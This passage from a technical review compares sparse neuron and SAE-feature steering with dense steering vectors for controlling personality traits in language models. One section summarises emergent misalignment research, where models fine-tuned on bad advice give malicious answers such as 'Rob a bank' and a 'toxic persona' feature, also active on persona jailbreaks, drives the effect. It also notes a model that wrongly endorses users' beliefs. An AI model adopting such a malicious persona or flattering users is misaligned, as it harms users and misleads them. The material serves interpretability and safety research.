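Steering vectors of equal length can also disturb the model by different amounts, because later layers respond to some directions more than others. At a dose of −0.5, steering with the random neuron made the text incoherent, while steering with neuron 7515 did not. Matching the neurons by how much they disturb unrelated text, as Sadeghi and Becker did for dense directions, would make the comparison fairer.

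The control also doesn't show why neuron 7515 works. The neuron may belong to a part of the model that handles social distance. Or its output vector may lie near the dense direction that separates guarded from eager replies, in which case any vector near that direction would have a similar effect. Comparing it with random neurons can't distinguish these explanations, because most of their output vectors would be nearly perpendicular to that direction. Chawla and Dhiman did not test dense steering or a prompt that asks for a distant character, and they acknowledge that both comparisons would help. The simplest dense comparison would add the mean difference from the same eight pairs at layer 9, scaled to the same length as the neuron's steering vector. To find out whether the model relies on the neuron, they would have to switch it off while the model writes guarded replies without steering.

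### Switching between warm and distant

Chawla and Dhiman also changed the sign of the dose between messages, using 0.3 for cool turns and −0.3 for warm ones. This is a stronger test of whether the sign controls the direction of the change, since a dose that only disturbed the model would not make its replies follow the schedule.

The final dialogues contained 24 planned switches. With neuron 7515, the replies moved in the planned direction at 18 to 21 of them, depending on the rater, and in the opposite direction at one or two. With a random neuron on the same schedule, they moved as planned at 7 to 9 switches and the wrong way at 7 to 12. In an earlier round with less regular schedules, the replies with neuron 7515 moved as planned at 34 of 57 switches and the wrong way at one, and the rating did not change at the other 22.

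Nearly all the movement came from the cool turns:

| Condition | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool turns | 3.38 | 3.43 | 3.05 |
| Warm turns | 1.55 | 1.45 | 1.39 |
| Unsteered | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.52 |

The warm turns scored about as distant as the unsteered ones, probably because Sam was already eager without steering and had little room to score lower on the distance scale. Turning the steering off might therefore have worked almost as well as reversing it. Reversing it may still have helped, since Sam's earlier cool replies remained in the conversation and could have influenced the next reply.

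### Human judgement and dodged questions

The evidence from people is limited. A reviewer blindly compared replies steered with neuron 7515 to replies steered with a random neuron. Whenever the reviewer noticed a difference, the neuron 7515 reply was more distant, but many pairs seemed about the same. Two colleagues reportedly agreed, though their individual answers were not available for the analysis. The three model raters were more consistent. Raters B and C gave the same distance score to 256 of 324 replies, but they may share biases.

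Without the character prompt, steering had little effect on ordinary assistant tasks. At a dose of 0.3, rated warmth fell from 3.28 to 3.06 out of 5 and task fulfilment from 4.06 to 3.97. With the character prompt, the drop in performance was clearer. When asked for 9 times 6, the unsteered character answered correctly in all three tries, and the characters steered with random neurons in eight of nine. Steered with neuron 7515, Sam answered correctly in one of three tries at a dose of 0.3 and two of three at 0.4. The other replies avoided the question, for example by saying "Who cares about math".

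Every number Sam gave was correct, so the edit seems to have made the character less willing to answer but no worse at arithmetic. Three tries per dose are too few to estimate how often this happens, but similar refusals could account for part of NPTI's losses on GSM8K.

Steering with neuron 7515 partly succeeded for one manner, distance, in one character played by one small model. The final test used new messages to guard against a neuron that works only on the original eight pairs, but Chawla and Dhiman had already chosen the neuron and the doses through several rounds of trial and error. Distance is also much narrower than a Big Five trait. It overlaps with low sociability and low warmth, but extraversion also includes assertiveness and energy, which nobody rated. Nobody scored the replies for the other traits either, and "Who cares about math" could count as disagreeable or unconscientious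 as easily as distant.

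## Sparse autoencoder features as an alternative to neurons

A single neuron can only change a model's activations along its own output vector, which may serve several unrelated purposes because of superposition. *Sparse autoencoders* (SAEs) provide a different set of units, called *features* or *latents*. Each feature is a direction in activation space, and an SAE rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

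OpenAI found one sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature that can turn GPT-4o from harmless to malicious. The evidence for Big Five traits is weaker. In a test on 26 fictional characters, vectors built from SAE features were about as accurate as ordinary dense vectors, and the comparison had problems.

### From activations to features and back

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. For a residual stream r of d numbers, they compute

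c = ReLU(rW_enc + b_enc)

r̂ = cW_dec + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The *code* c has one entry per feature, and there are usually far more features than d. Row k of W_dec is the direction of feature k, written fₖ. Training adjusts both matrices and both biases to minimise

‖r − r̂‖² + β Σ|cₖ|

The first term is the *reconstruction error*, which is large when the decoder fails to rebuild the activation. The second penalises large codes, so most entries end up at zero. β sets the balance between the two. Some SAEs enforce sparsity directly instead. For example, OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4o has 2.1 million features and keeps only the 64 largest entries for each token.

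Suppose the stream has two dimensions and the dictionary has three features, f₁ = (0.6, 0.8), f₂ = (0.8, −0.6) and f₃ = (−1, 0). Let the encoder use the same directions as the decoder, with no biases. For r = (1.2, 1.6), the dot products with the features are 2, 0 and −1.2. The code is therefore (2, 0, 0), and the decoder returns 2f₁ = (1.2, 1.6), which equals r.

Raising the first entry of the code by 1 adds f₁ to the stream, which becomes (1.8, 2.4). Now let the next feed-forward block have three neurons with input weights (1, 0), (−1, 2) and (0.5, −1). Ignoring the rescaling that models apply before each block, their pre-activations change like this:

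| Neuron | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | −1.0 | −1.5 |

Changing one entry of the code changed both coordinates of the stream and all three neurons. In a real model, changing one feature likewise affects nearly every neuron in the next block. A trait could therefore be represented by a single feature and still involve thousands of neurons, so whether it counts as localised depends on whether we count features or neurons.

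Steering with several features has the same form as DPN-LE's edit. If Δc is the mean code of high-trait texts minus that of low-trait texts, and m is a mask that keeps the chosen features, the intervention adds (m ⊙ Δc)W_dec to the stream. The full dense difference between the two kinds of text is

Δr = ΔcW_dec + Δe

where Δe is the difference in what the SAE failed to reconstruct. An SAE method therefore leaves out the features outside the mask and everything the dictionary doesn't capture.

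### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect by fine-tuning on bad advice and used an SAE to look for its cause.

Each of their training sets had about 6,000 answers that were wrong in a single field, such as health or car maintenance. They gave every model the same 44 prompts on a range of subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The misalignment score is the share of answers in which a GPT-4o grader found malicious intent or encouragement of illegal or unethical acts. The original model scored 0%, the model trained on insecure code 20%, and eight models trained on bad advice between 56% and 71%. A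 model trained on wrong car-maintenance advice answered "Rob a bank" when asked for quick ways to make money.

The search for responsible features had four steps:

1. Train an SAE on the middle layer of the base model, before any chat training.
2. Compute each feature's average activation on the 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning on bad data, and keep the 1,000 features that rose most.
3. Add each feature's direction to the original GPT-4o, at 0.4 times the typical length of the residual stream, and keep the 40 that cause the most misalignment.
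4. For each of these, find the highest strength at which no more than 10% of answers are incoherent, and keep the ten strongest features.

Each feature's number is its rank in step 2. The last column gives GPT-4o's misalignment score when the researchers steered it with that feature alone.

| Feature | Label | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Toxic persona | 57% |
| 89 | Sarcastic advice | 43% |
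| 31 | Sarcasm and satire | 38% |
| 55 | Sarcasm in fiction | 23% |
| 340 | "What not to do" | 15% |
| 274 | Conflict in fiction | 9% |
| 401 | Miscellaneous fiction | 8% |
| 249 | Understatement | 7% |
| 269 | Scathing review | 6% |
| 573 | First-person narrative | 6% |

These pushes were about as large as the ones Chawla and Dhiman applied through a single neuron, so some of the effect could come from general disturbance. But disturbance alone can't explain the 57% score, because the tenth-strongest of 1,000 candidates produced a score of only 6%. A large rise in activation is also a poor guide to a feature's effect, since nine features rose more than the toxic persona feature and none of them made the list.

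OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that steering the fine-tuned models in the opposite direction reduced misalignment, almost eliminating it in the insecure-code model but not in the one trained on bad legal advice. The summary also calls adding a single vector a "blunt instrument", because strengths high enough to cause misalignment sometimes made answers incoherent or cut them short.

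### What the toxic persona feature represents

In ordinary text, feature 10 is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it activates on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, especially those that ask the model to play a character without rules. Its peak activation separated these persona jailbreaks from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93. When Wang and colleagues steered GPT-4o with feature 10, the model answered like a comically evil character.

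Their explanation is that the model learns many personas from its training text, including bad ones. Fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens a persona that would give such answers, along with that persona's other habits. Some reasoning models they trained to give bad answers mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning, which fits this explanation.

The feature can also give an early warning of misalignment. Its activation rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. But the feature doesn't respond to every kind of misalignment. Some models fine-tuned on answers written by people gave mildly misaligned and often incoherent replies, although feature 10 was barely active in them.

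The steering results show that feature 10 is sufficient to cause misalignment. They are weaker evidence that the fine-tuned models depend on it, because steering a model strongly away from a persona can improve its behaviour whatever caused the problem. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, for example, examined features whose activation fell after training on bad advice. The one that fell most is strongly active at the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models, with less than 1% incoherence. Yet suppressing many of the features that worked best for repair did little to make the original model misaligned. Fine-tuning evidently changes at least two things, strengthening bad personas and weakening the default one, and correcting either can improve the answers.

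Such a direction can also be found without an SAE. Wang and colleagues note that Soligo and colleagues used the mean difference between aligned and misaligned answers, which gave a dense vector that could also cause or reduce misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites Soligo and colleagues' finding that separately trained models converge on nearly the same direction. The SAE added units whose meaning researchers could investigate one at a time, which suggested the persona explanation. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) describes similar work on Llama and Qwen, so the approach isn't limited to GPT-4o.

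### Big Five vectors in SAE space

The simplest way to apply SAEs to personality is to find one feature per trait. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) used the same kind of comparison as in their study of everyday dilemmas, pairing reactions to the same situation that were high or low in a trait. They looked for features active in many more sentences of one kind than the other. This is like NPTI's firing-frequency rule, but counts sentences rather than tokens. Because such features don't always affect the output, they steered with each candidate at a range of strengths and kept only those whose effect rose steadily with strength.

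Tang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *DeSRPA*, combine many features instead. DeSRPA is a system for playing characters aloud, in which Qwen3-4B writes the lines and a separate model speaks them. Its vectors cover 30 *facets*, six for each Big Five trait. For each facet, training looks for a sparse shift v that moves a code c towards μ⁺, the average code (or *centroid*) of texts at the high end, and away from μ⁻, the centroid for the low end. With c′ = c + v, the loss is

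‖c′ − μ⁺‖² − ‖c′ − μ⁻‖² + L_LM + λ Σ|vₖ|

where L_LM is a penalty for worse text. Expanding the squares simplifies the first two terms to

−2c′ · (μ⁺ − μ⁻) + constant

These terms reward movement along the difference between the centroids and never penalise going too far. For a single feature with a high centroid at 3 and a low centroid at 1, their sum falls from −4 when c′ reaches the high centroid to −12 when it overshoots to 5.

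The last term is a sparsity penalty that adds λ to the loss for each unit of change in a feature. Without L_LM, v would stay at zero for every feature whose centroids differ by less than λ/2 and grow without limit for the rest. The penalty therefore works much like DPN-LE's rule of keeping only the largest mean differences. L_LM is the only term that can stop v from growing in the remaining features.

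The loss comes from *SAE-SSV* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which steered sentiment, political slant and truthfulness. In Llama 3.1 8B, its vectors made 63.2% of texts positive, compared with 45.6% for CAA, the dense mean-difference method. But *SAE-SSV* optimised its own vectors and left CAA's as simple averages. Optimising a dense vector with the same loss would show how much of the gain comes from the SAE.

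### Results against dense vectors

The facet data come from an earlier paper by the same group, *Facet-Level Persona Control by Trait-Activated Routing* (Tang, Wan and colleagues, 2026). A language model wrote 250 pairs of short first-person sentences for each facet, 15,000 sentences in all. The two sentences in each pair describe different behaviour in the same situation. Ten psychology students checked a sample.

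This paper's main loss instead treats the two centroids as classes and trains v so that a shifted low-end code has a higher cosine similarity to the high centroid than to the low one. When the researchers trained with only a distance loss, the shifted codes moved away from both centroids, and accuracy fell below that of the untrained vectors. DeSRPA's published loss, however, has distance terms and no contrastive term. Its language-modelling penalty may compensate, but the DeSRPA paper doesn't test this.

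The earlier paper compares SAE vectors with CAA on 26 characters. Each model played every character and answered 44 open-ended questions about the Big Five, and GPT-4o judged the personality it showed. The table gives the number of characters for whom all five traits were correct, calculated from the published percentages. The "contextual" questions are versions that specify a situation.

| Method | Qwen3-4B, original | Qwen3-4B, contextual | Mistral-7B, original | Mistral-7B, contextual |
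|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personality control | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Prompt | 13 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| CAA | 19 | 20 | 20 | 22 |
| SAE | 20 | 20 | 19 | 21 |
| CAA and prompt | 21 | 21 | 10 | 12 |
| SAE and prompt | 21 | 23 | 22 | 23 |

Without a prompt, the SAE and CAA vectors never differ by more than one character. The SAE vectors' clearest advantage is the quality of Mistral's answers. On the original questions, 29.1% of the answers steered with CAA had faults such as repetition or dropping the role, compared with 7.0% for the SAE vectors.

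Tang and colleagues suggest that the SAE vectors are "purer". However, they added the SAE vector at one middle layer and a CAA vector at every layer, and steering at every layer could by itself make the text less stable. Adding a CAA vector only at the same middle layer would be a fairer comparison.

The largest gap in the table, 22 characters against 10, is also suspect. The paper attributes it to interference between CAA and the prompt. But in Mistral, CAA with the prompt performed almost exactly like the prompt alone, with similar accuracy, similar errors on individual traits, and 1.8% faulty answers compared with 1.6%. Interference would be unlikely to produce such similar results. A vector too weak to have much effect in that condition would explain them better.

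DeSRPA doesn't compare its method with steering along dense directions. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated DeSRPA's personality consistency at 0.7615, compared with 0.7235 when the vectors were removed from the language model. This gain is modest, and it doesn't show how much the personality vectors contribute, because the comparison removes the vectors for personality, context and speaking style together.

### Splitting, absorption and gaps in the dictionary

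SAEs are promising mainly because each feature should mix fewer meanings than a neuron does. The sparsity penalty encourages this but also distorts the dictionary of features.

One distortion is *feature splitting*, in which several similar features each cover part of what a person would consider one concept. An "outgoing" feature might split into features for parties, for meeting strangers and for leading a group. Some may get high selection scores while others with similar effects rank low. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* tested how much this matters for steering sentiment, toxicity and the handling of conflicting facts. It built sets of 100 features by combining the 50 top-ranked features with 50 chosen at random from ranks 50 to 150. Some of these sets steered better than the top 100 features.

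The paper addresses splitting by replacing some of the selected features with close neighbours of the top-ranked ones. This improved the success rate in all 24 combinations of model, task and selection method, but the median gain was about 1.2 percentage points and the largest was 4.5. Splitting is therefore a small problem when an intervention uses many features, though it could matter more for methods that rely on one feature per trait.

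*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. A specific feature takes over part of a general one, so the general feature is inactive on some texts where it should be active. This happens because it can lower the sparsity penalty in the training loss. Suppose "sociable" and "party" have perpendicular directions of length one, and a text about a party contains one unit of each. Using both features adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. A single feature pointing halfway between them can represent the same activation with a value of √2, which adds only about 1.41. If party texts are common enough, training favours the combined feature, and the "sociable" feature is then zero on some of the most sociable texts.

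Absorption matters less for steering than for measurement. Adding the "sociable" direction has the same effect on the residual stream whether or not its feature was active. But a monitor that tracks the feature would miss the party texts, and a search based on average activation would rank the feature too low.

The dictionary also may not fully reconstruct an activation. In the two-dimensional example, if the SAE can use only one feature to represent (1.4, 1.5), its closest approximation is 2.04f₁, or about (1.22, 1.63), which leaves an error of (0.18, −0.13). Adding a feature's direction to the original stream preserves this error, while replacing the stream with the SAE's reconstruction removes it. In both cases, a search over features cannot find trait information that exists only in the error.

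Such gaps are likely when the training text differs from the text being studied. Tang and colleagues trained their SAE on WikiText-103, about 100 million words of Wikipedia, which contains little first-person talk about feelings or habits. OpenAI trained its SAE on 136 billion tokens of the kind of data used to train GPT-4o. Neither facet paper reports how much of the difference between high and low texts its SAE fails to reconstruct.

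### Choosing features by their effect

Even with a good dictionary, the result depends on how researchers select features from it. Courtis and Hu (2026), in *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs*, average the activations and then encode the average, instead of averaging the codes. As a result, a feature that is active only in some situations can disappear from the ranking. Suppose a feature's input to ReLU is 2 on a fifth of extraverted texts and −1 on the rest. Its average code is 0.4, but its average input is −0.4, which ReLU turns into zero.

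A larger problem is that most rankings measure association. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, rank features by an estimate of their effect on a particular answer:

attribution = −(g · f) × ((r − r̄) · f)

Here f is the feature's direction, r̄ is the average activation over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the answer's loss, so a small change in the activation along g makes the answer less likely. The first factor measures how strongly the feature can promote the answer, and the second measures how far the feature is above its average level. A feature that is 3 units above average and adds 0.1 to the answer's log-probability per unit scores 0.3. One that is 0.5 units above average but adds 2 per unit scores 1.0. Attribution therefore ranks the second feature higher, while ranking by activation would put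 the first ahead.

They applied this to a model fine-tuned on wrong health information, comparing misaligned and acceptable answers to the same prompts. More of the top 100 features could steer the model towards or away from misalignment when features were ranked by attribution than when they were ranked by activation difference. The method also needs only one model, whereas the original search compared a model before and after fine-tuning. Nobody has yet reported using it to find Big Five features. Weak feature selection may be part of the reason SAE vectors do no better than CAA for those traits.

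Better selection does not guarantee that behaviours can be controlled separately. Dupre la Tour and Mossing also studied a model that endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have, and the same feature ranked first for both this fault and misalignment. The feature is most active on heated political argument, and steering with it produces provocative, extreme text. It also had the strongest causal effect on both faults, with a 53% increase in misalignment and a 40% increase in undesirable endorsement. A feature with a fairly clear meaning can therefore still cause spillover, because one manner of speaking contributes to several behaviours.

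## Sparse and dense interventions tested against each other

Choosing units by their effect on the output also works for neurons. In one direct comparison, steering 64 neurons chosen this way made models perform simple tasks far more accurately than steering with a dense vector did. Like most comparisons of sparse and dense steering, this one did not test personality. The sparse methods in these studies usually differ from the dense ones in more than sparsity, and part of their advantage comes from fitting the edit more carefully. Nobody appears to have published a comparison for a Big Five trait in which only the sparsity differs.

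### Distributed Sparse Interventions

Ernst and colleagues built Distributed Sparse Interventions (DSI) to make a model carry out a task without seeing worked examples of it. The tasks include naming a country's capital and picking the fruit from a list of three words. DSI's neurons are coordinates of attention-head outputs, unlike the feed-forward neurons that NPTI and DPN-LE edit. It chooses them in four steps:

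1. Run the model on 100 prompts that contain ten worked examples and 100 that contain none, and compute each neuron's mean difference s.
2. On the prompts without examples, compute the gradient g, which estimates how much the correct answer's score changes per unit of change in the neuron. DSI uses a modified gradient because raw ones can be unreliable.
3. Keep the n neurons with the largest products g · s, the predicted gain from adding the difference.
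4. Adjust the choice of neurons and the strength of each one for up to 50 steps, so that the correct answers become more likely. The number of neurons never exceeds n.

The last step matters because neurons interact. Suppose the score of the correct answer is the product of two activations, both equal to 1. The gradient for each is 1, so the predicted gain from raising both by 1 is 2. The actual score rises from 1 to 4, a gain of 3. If the method raises one activation and then recomputes the gradient, it predicts a gain of 2 from raising the other, which brings the total to the correct 3.

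The dense method in the comparison, *function vectors*, averages the outputs of attention heads that matter for a range of tasks and adds the result to the residual stream at one layer. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks whose answer appears in the prompt and six whose answer does not. The function vector results use the best layer for each task. The method could not be applied directly to Gemma 3, which has an extra normalisation layer.

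| Model | Answer in prompt? | Function vector | 64 neurons, one shared strength | 64 neurons, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | No | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Yes | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 3 4B | No | – | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Yes | – | 0.74 | 0.96 |

DSI outperforms function vectors by a wide margin using fewer than 0.1% of the attention neurons. Using thousands of neurons instead of 64 added only 0.01 to 0.03. But the refinement in step 4 accounts for 60% to 72% of DSI's lead, and the function vectors received no comparable tuning for each task. Even the unrefined version uses the correct answers to choose its neurons. Comparing DSI with a dense vector trained on the same prompts to make the same answers more likely would show how much of the lead comes from sparsity.

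Spreading the edit over many layers probably explains little of DSI's lead, because DSI also worked well within a single layer when it could use 64 or more neurons. With fewer neurons, spreading the edit helped considerably. The tasks are much narrower than a personality trait, and Ernst and colleagues checked only the first token of each answer.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on open-ended text. Its concepts came from automatic labels of SAE features, with 500 for each of four layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Many concern subject matter or wording, such as references to candy or uses of the word "next", and few resemble a personality trait. Methods that learn from labelled data could use up to 144 examples per concept, half of them containing the concept.

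A judge model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for containing the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which punishes a low score on any one of them. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5, and any rating of 0 makes the overall score 0. The benchmark chooses the steering strength on five instructions and tests it on five others. These are the averages over the four layers:

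| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, the best fine-tuning method | 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained to detect and produce the concept | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 |
| First principal component of the concept texts | 0.105 |
| Linear probe's direction | 0.098 |
| Vector trained only to produce the concept | 0.026 |

Five of these methods each add one dense vector, estimated from the same examples, at the same layer, yet their scores differ about twentyfold. Outperforming one dense vector is therefore weak evidence against dense steering in general. This is another reason not to conclude from NPTI's lead over ActAdd, an early dense method, that steering neurons works better than steering along directions.

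The benchmark also confirms that units that detect a concept well may steer poorly. The probe detected concepts about as well as the mean difference (AUROC 0.940 against 0.942) but scored less than half as high on steering. Choosing SAE features by how well they detected the concept raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, but their steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

Later work has changed the ranking. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled data to select and label SAE features, which brought them close to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that scored 0.615 in the original comparison. The low SAE score in that comparison was therefore partly a result of how Wu and colleagues chose the features. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports an activation-steering method that beat prompting, the previous leader, at layer 20 in both models.

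Ernst and colleagues ran DSI on the layer-20 concepts, again editing attention coordinates throughout the model. DSI performed about as well as recent dense methods when it could change as many neurons as the stream has dimensions (2,304 in the smaller model and 3,584 in the larger), and also when it could change only 1,024. With 64 neurons it scored lower, and the researchers describe this score as on par with "dense steering baselines", presumably simpler methods such as the mean difference. Open-ended text therefore seems to need many more neurons than a one-word answer does.

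The chosen sets also contain neurons that are not specific to one concept. Ernst and colleagues examined 150 concepts that DSI steered well in Gemma-2-9B, using 256 neurons for each. The concepts ranged from grammar to emotion, yet 81 neurons appeared in more than 80% of the sets. So close to a third of a typical set may help the model express almost any concept. A search for extraversion neurons could also pick up these general neurons, and comparing the sets for all five traits would reveal them.

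### Steering with at most 100 coordinates

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, argue that dense steering is inefficient because it changes helpful and harmful coordinates together. Their method, AUSteer, changes at most 100 coordinates. One version edits attention-head coordinates and the other edits the feed-forward block. The paper counts 4,096 coordinates per layer in LLaMA-2-7B, which is the width of the residual stream, so the second version apparently edits the block's output rather than its neurons.

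AUSteer uses up to 1,000 contrastive pairs, such as the same question followed by the right answer in one text and a wrong answer in the other. It scores each coordinate by r, the share of pairs in which the coordinate changes in its more common direction. If the value is higher with the right answer in 900 of 1,000 pairs, r is 0.9. AUSteer then multiplies the coordinate's current value by 1 + αr if it is usually higher with the right answer, and by 1 − αr if it is usually lower. At α = 10 and r = 0.9, the factors are 10 and −8.

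The paper says that this scaling preserves the sign of the activation, but the second factor reverses the sign at every strength used in the main experiments. The first factor can also move an activation in the wrong direction. For example, a coordinate that averages −1 with right answers and −3 with wrong ones should rise, but multiplying a value of −2 by 10 lowers it to −20.

AUSteer nevertheless beat the other methods on average. All of them used the same contrastive pairs, and each was tuned separately. CAA adds a dense mean difference to the residual stream, and SADI rescales selected attention heads. The table shows average accuracy on five tests of common sense, reading and arithmetic.

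| Model | Unsteered | CAA | SADI | AUSteer, attention | AUSteer, feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 56.0 | 58.5 | 59.5 | 59.6 | 61.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78.2 | 81.1 | 82.1 | 82.8 | 84.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.6 | 80.6 | 80.8 | 83.2 | 81.5 |

The better version of AUSteer leads CAA by 2.6 to 2.9 points. An ablation in Gemma suggests that sparsity accounts for only part of that lead. When Feng, Li and colleagues kept AUSteer's coordinates but added a fixed mean difference to each, as dense methods do, accuracy was 82.1, one point above CAA. So about two-thirds of the lead comes from scaling the activations instead of adding a constant. The remaining point could come from sparsity or from editing a different part of the model.

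They also ran a random control, which NPTI and DPN-LE lack. Editing random coordinates gave 79.1, less than a point above the unsteered model, so AUSteer's gains depend on which coordinates it edits.

A further experiment on COPA, a test of cause and effect, increased the number of edited coordinates. LLaMA-2-7B scored 70.8 without steering and 82.8 with fewer than 100 edited coordinates. The score fell to 77.2 with 200, 73.2 with 500 and 70.8 with 1,000. Feng, Li and colleagues conclude that steering should be limited to a few relevant coordinates. But CAA changes all 4,096 coordinates of the stream and scored 75.2 on the same test, so a wide edit can help. The wider edits may have scored lower because the method multiplies coordinate values. The main experiments searched strengths from 1 to 100, and even at α = 1 a coordinate with r = 0.9 nearly doubles. If the wider edits used the same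 range, they were not tested at strengths below 1.

AUSteer also did well on open-ended answers, which are closer to personality control. A judge compared steered and unsteered answers to 200 prompts, and the score was the steered model's win rate minus the original's. The feed-forward version scored 22, 30 and 34 points in the three models, compared with 11, 23.5 and 27 for CAA. With 200 prompts, each figure has a standard error of up to 7 points, so the consistent ordering is better evidence than any single gap. Three human raters saw smaller differences, rating AUSteer at most 0.2 points above SADI for quality and alignment on a five-point scale.

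### Six tests of control

Accuracy at one chosen strength leaves out much of what a user would want from a method of control. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, proposes measuring six properties:

| Property | Measure |
|---|---|
| Reachability | Remaining distance to the target output, as a share of the starting distance |
| Signed reversal | Whether the opposite edit moves a target-side prompt back to the source behaviour |
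| Dose response | Whether the effect grows steadily with strength |
| Feedback control | Whether adjusting only the strength can reach several set targets |
| Off-target preservation | Change in next-word probabilities on unrelated prompts |
| Held-out reuse | Whether the edit, or only its location, works on new prompts |

Zhang tested edits at up to eight sites, such as attention heads, pushing each site along a dense direction. These interventions are sparse in components but not in neurons, and Zhang mainly compared ways of choosing the sites.

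The choice of sites made a large difference. On a task in which GPT-2 small chooses between two names, one selection method left 20% of the distance to the target, while random sites left 75%. On science and technology exam questions in Qwen3-4B, another method left 6%, while random sites left 117%, meaning they moved the output further from the target on average. These tests used the same prompts for fitting and evaluation.

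The results depended just as much on how the directions were computed. Zhang's best results used a separate direction for each test prompt, computed from the difference between that prompt and a partner prompt that already shows the wanted behaviour. Ordinary steering has to use a direction averaged over training prompts. On exam questions, signed reversal passed in 44 of 48 runs with prompt-specific directions and in none with average ones. A method can therefore look highly controllable because it was tested with information that a user would not have.

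The six properties also failed to occur together in other cases. For refusals in Qwen3-1.7B, all 48 dose curves rose perfectly steadily, but no run passed the reversal test. For exam questions, editing only eight sites still caused large side effects, with an average change in word probabilities on unrelated prompts more than 100 times Zhang's threshold. On new exam questions, the unchanged edit recovered about 2% of the intended change. Refitting the strengths at the same sites recovered about 99%, but the refit used the target outputs for those new questions.

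The average directions transferred better for sentiment, which is closer to personality, than for exam answers. With two of the selection methods, frozen edits recovered about 94% of the intended average change on new prompts, although the standard deviation between runs was more than 50 percentage points. None of these runs passed the reversal test.

That result is a reason to report the upward and downward effects of a personality edit separately. PersonalityBench adds them. If an unsteered model rates 3 out of 5 on a trait, an edit that can raise the rating to 5 but can't lower it scores 5 + (6 − 3) = 8 out of 10, the same as an edit that can move the rating one point in each direction.

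### How much of a vector a mask keeps

Some of the difference between sparse and dense steering can be calculated before running any behavioural test. DPN-LE, the method of Zheng and colleagues, keeps roughly the largest 0.5% of the entries in a layer's difference vector s. With m as the mask, the share of the squared length that survives is

q = ‖m ⊙ s‖² / ‖s‖²

The dot product of the masked vector with s equals the masked vector's squared length, so the cosine between the two vectors is √q.

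Suppose the entries of s follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The largest 0.5% are then those above t = 2.81 in absolute value, and they hold

q = 2tφ(t) + 0.005 ≈ 0.044 + 0.005 = 0.049

of the squared length, where φ is the normal density. The cosine is √0.049 ≈ 0.22, which corresponds to an angle of 77 degrees. A random 0.5% of the entries would hold about 0.5% of the squared length, with a cosine of 0.07.

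If a few neurons have unusually large differences, the mask keeps more:

| Distribution of the entries | Squared length in the largest 0.5% | Cosine with the full vector |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.9% | 0.22 |
| Laplace (heavier tails) | 10% | 0.32 |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom (much heavier tails) | 29% | 0.53 |

At the same γ, the masked edit moves the neurons only q times as far along s as the full edit does. In the normal case, γ would have to be about 4.5 times larger to match the full vector's length and about 20 times larger to match its movement along s. Yet DPN-LE controls traits well at strengths near 1. Trait differences may have heavy tails, in which case the mask keeps much more than 5%. Alternatively, the full vector at γ = 1 may be far stronger than necessary, or later layers may respond mainly to the part that the mask keeps.

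Measuring q for a trait would help to separate these explanations, but nobody seems to have published a figure. The nearest measurement is for refusal directions in the residual stream. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) found that 51% to 54% of the coordinates held 95% of the squared length in four models. They interpret this as concentration in a subset of coordinates, but if the entries were normally distributed, the same fraction of coordinates would hold almost as much, 93% to 95%. Entries measured over neurons could still have heavier tails, because neurons form a privileged basis and the residual stream's coordinates do not.

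The share of a steering vector's length held by a set of coordinates also doesn't determine their share of its effect. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) removed 85% to 96% of the coordinates of refusal vectors and kept most of their effect.

The cosine for a trait should also be measured in the residual stream, between (m ⊙ s)W₂ and sW₂, because the output weights can change the angle between the two vectors. If this cosine is close to 1, the masked edit closely approximates the dense one. If it is low and both edits control the trait, the next step is to add only what the mask removed, (1 − m) ⊙ s. If this remainder also controls the trait, the selected neurons are not the only ones that can produce it. If the remainder has little effect even at high strength, the mask has kept the part of the vector that controls the trait.

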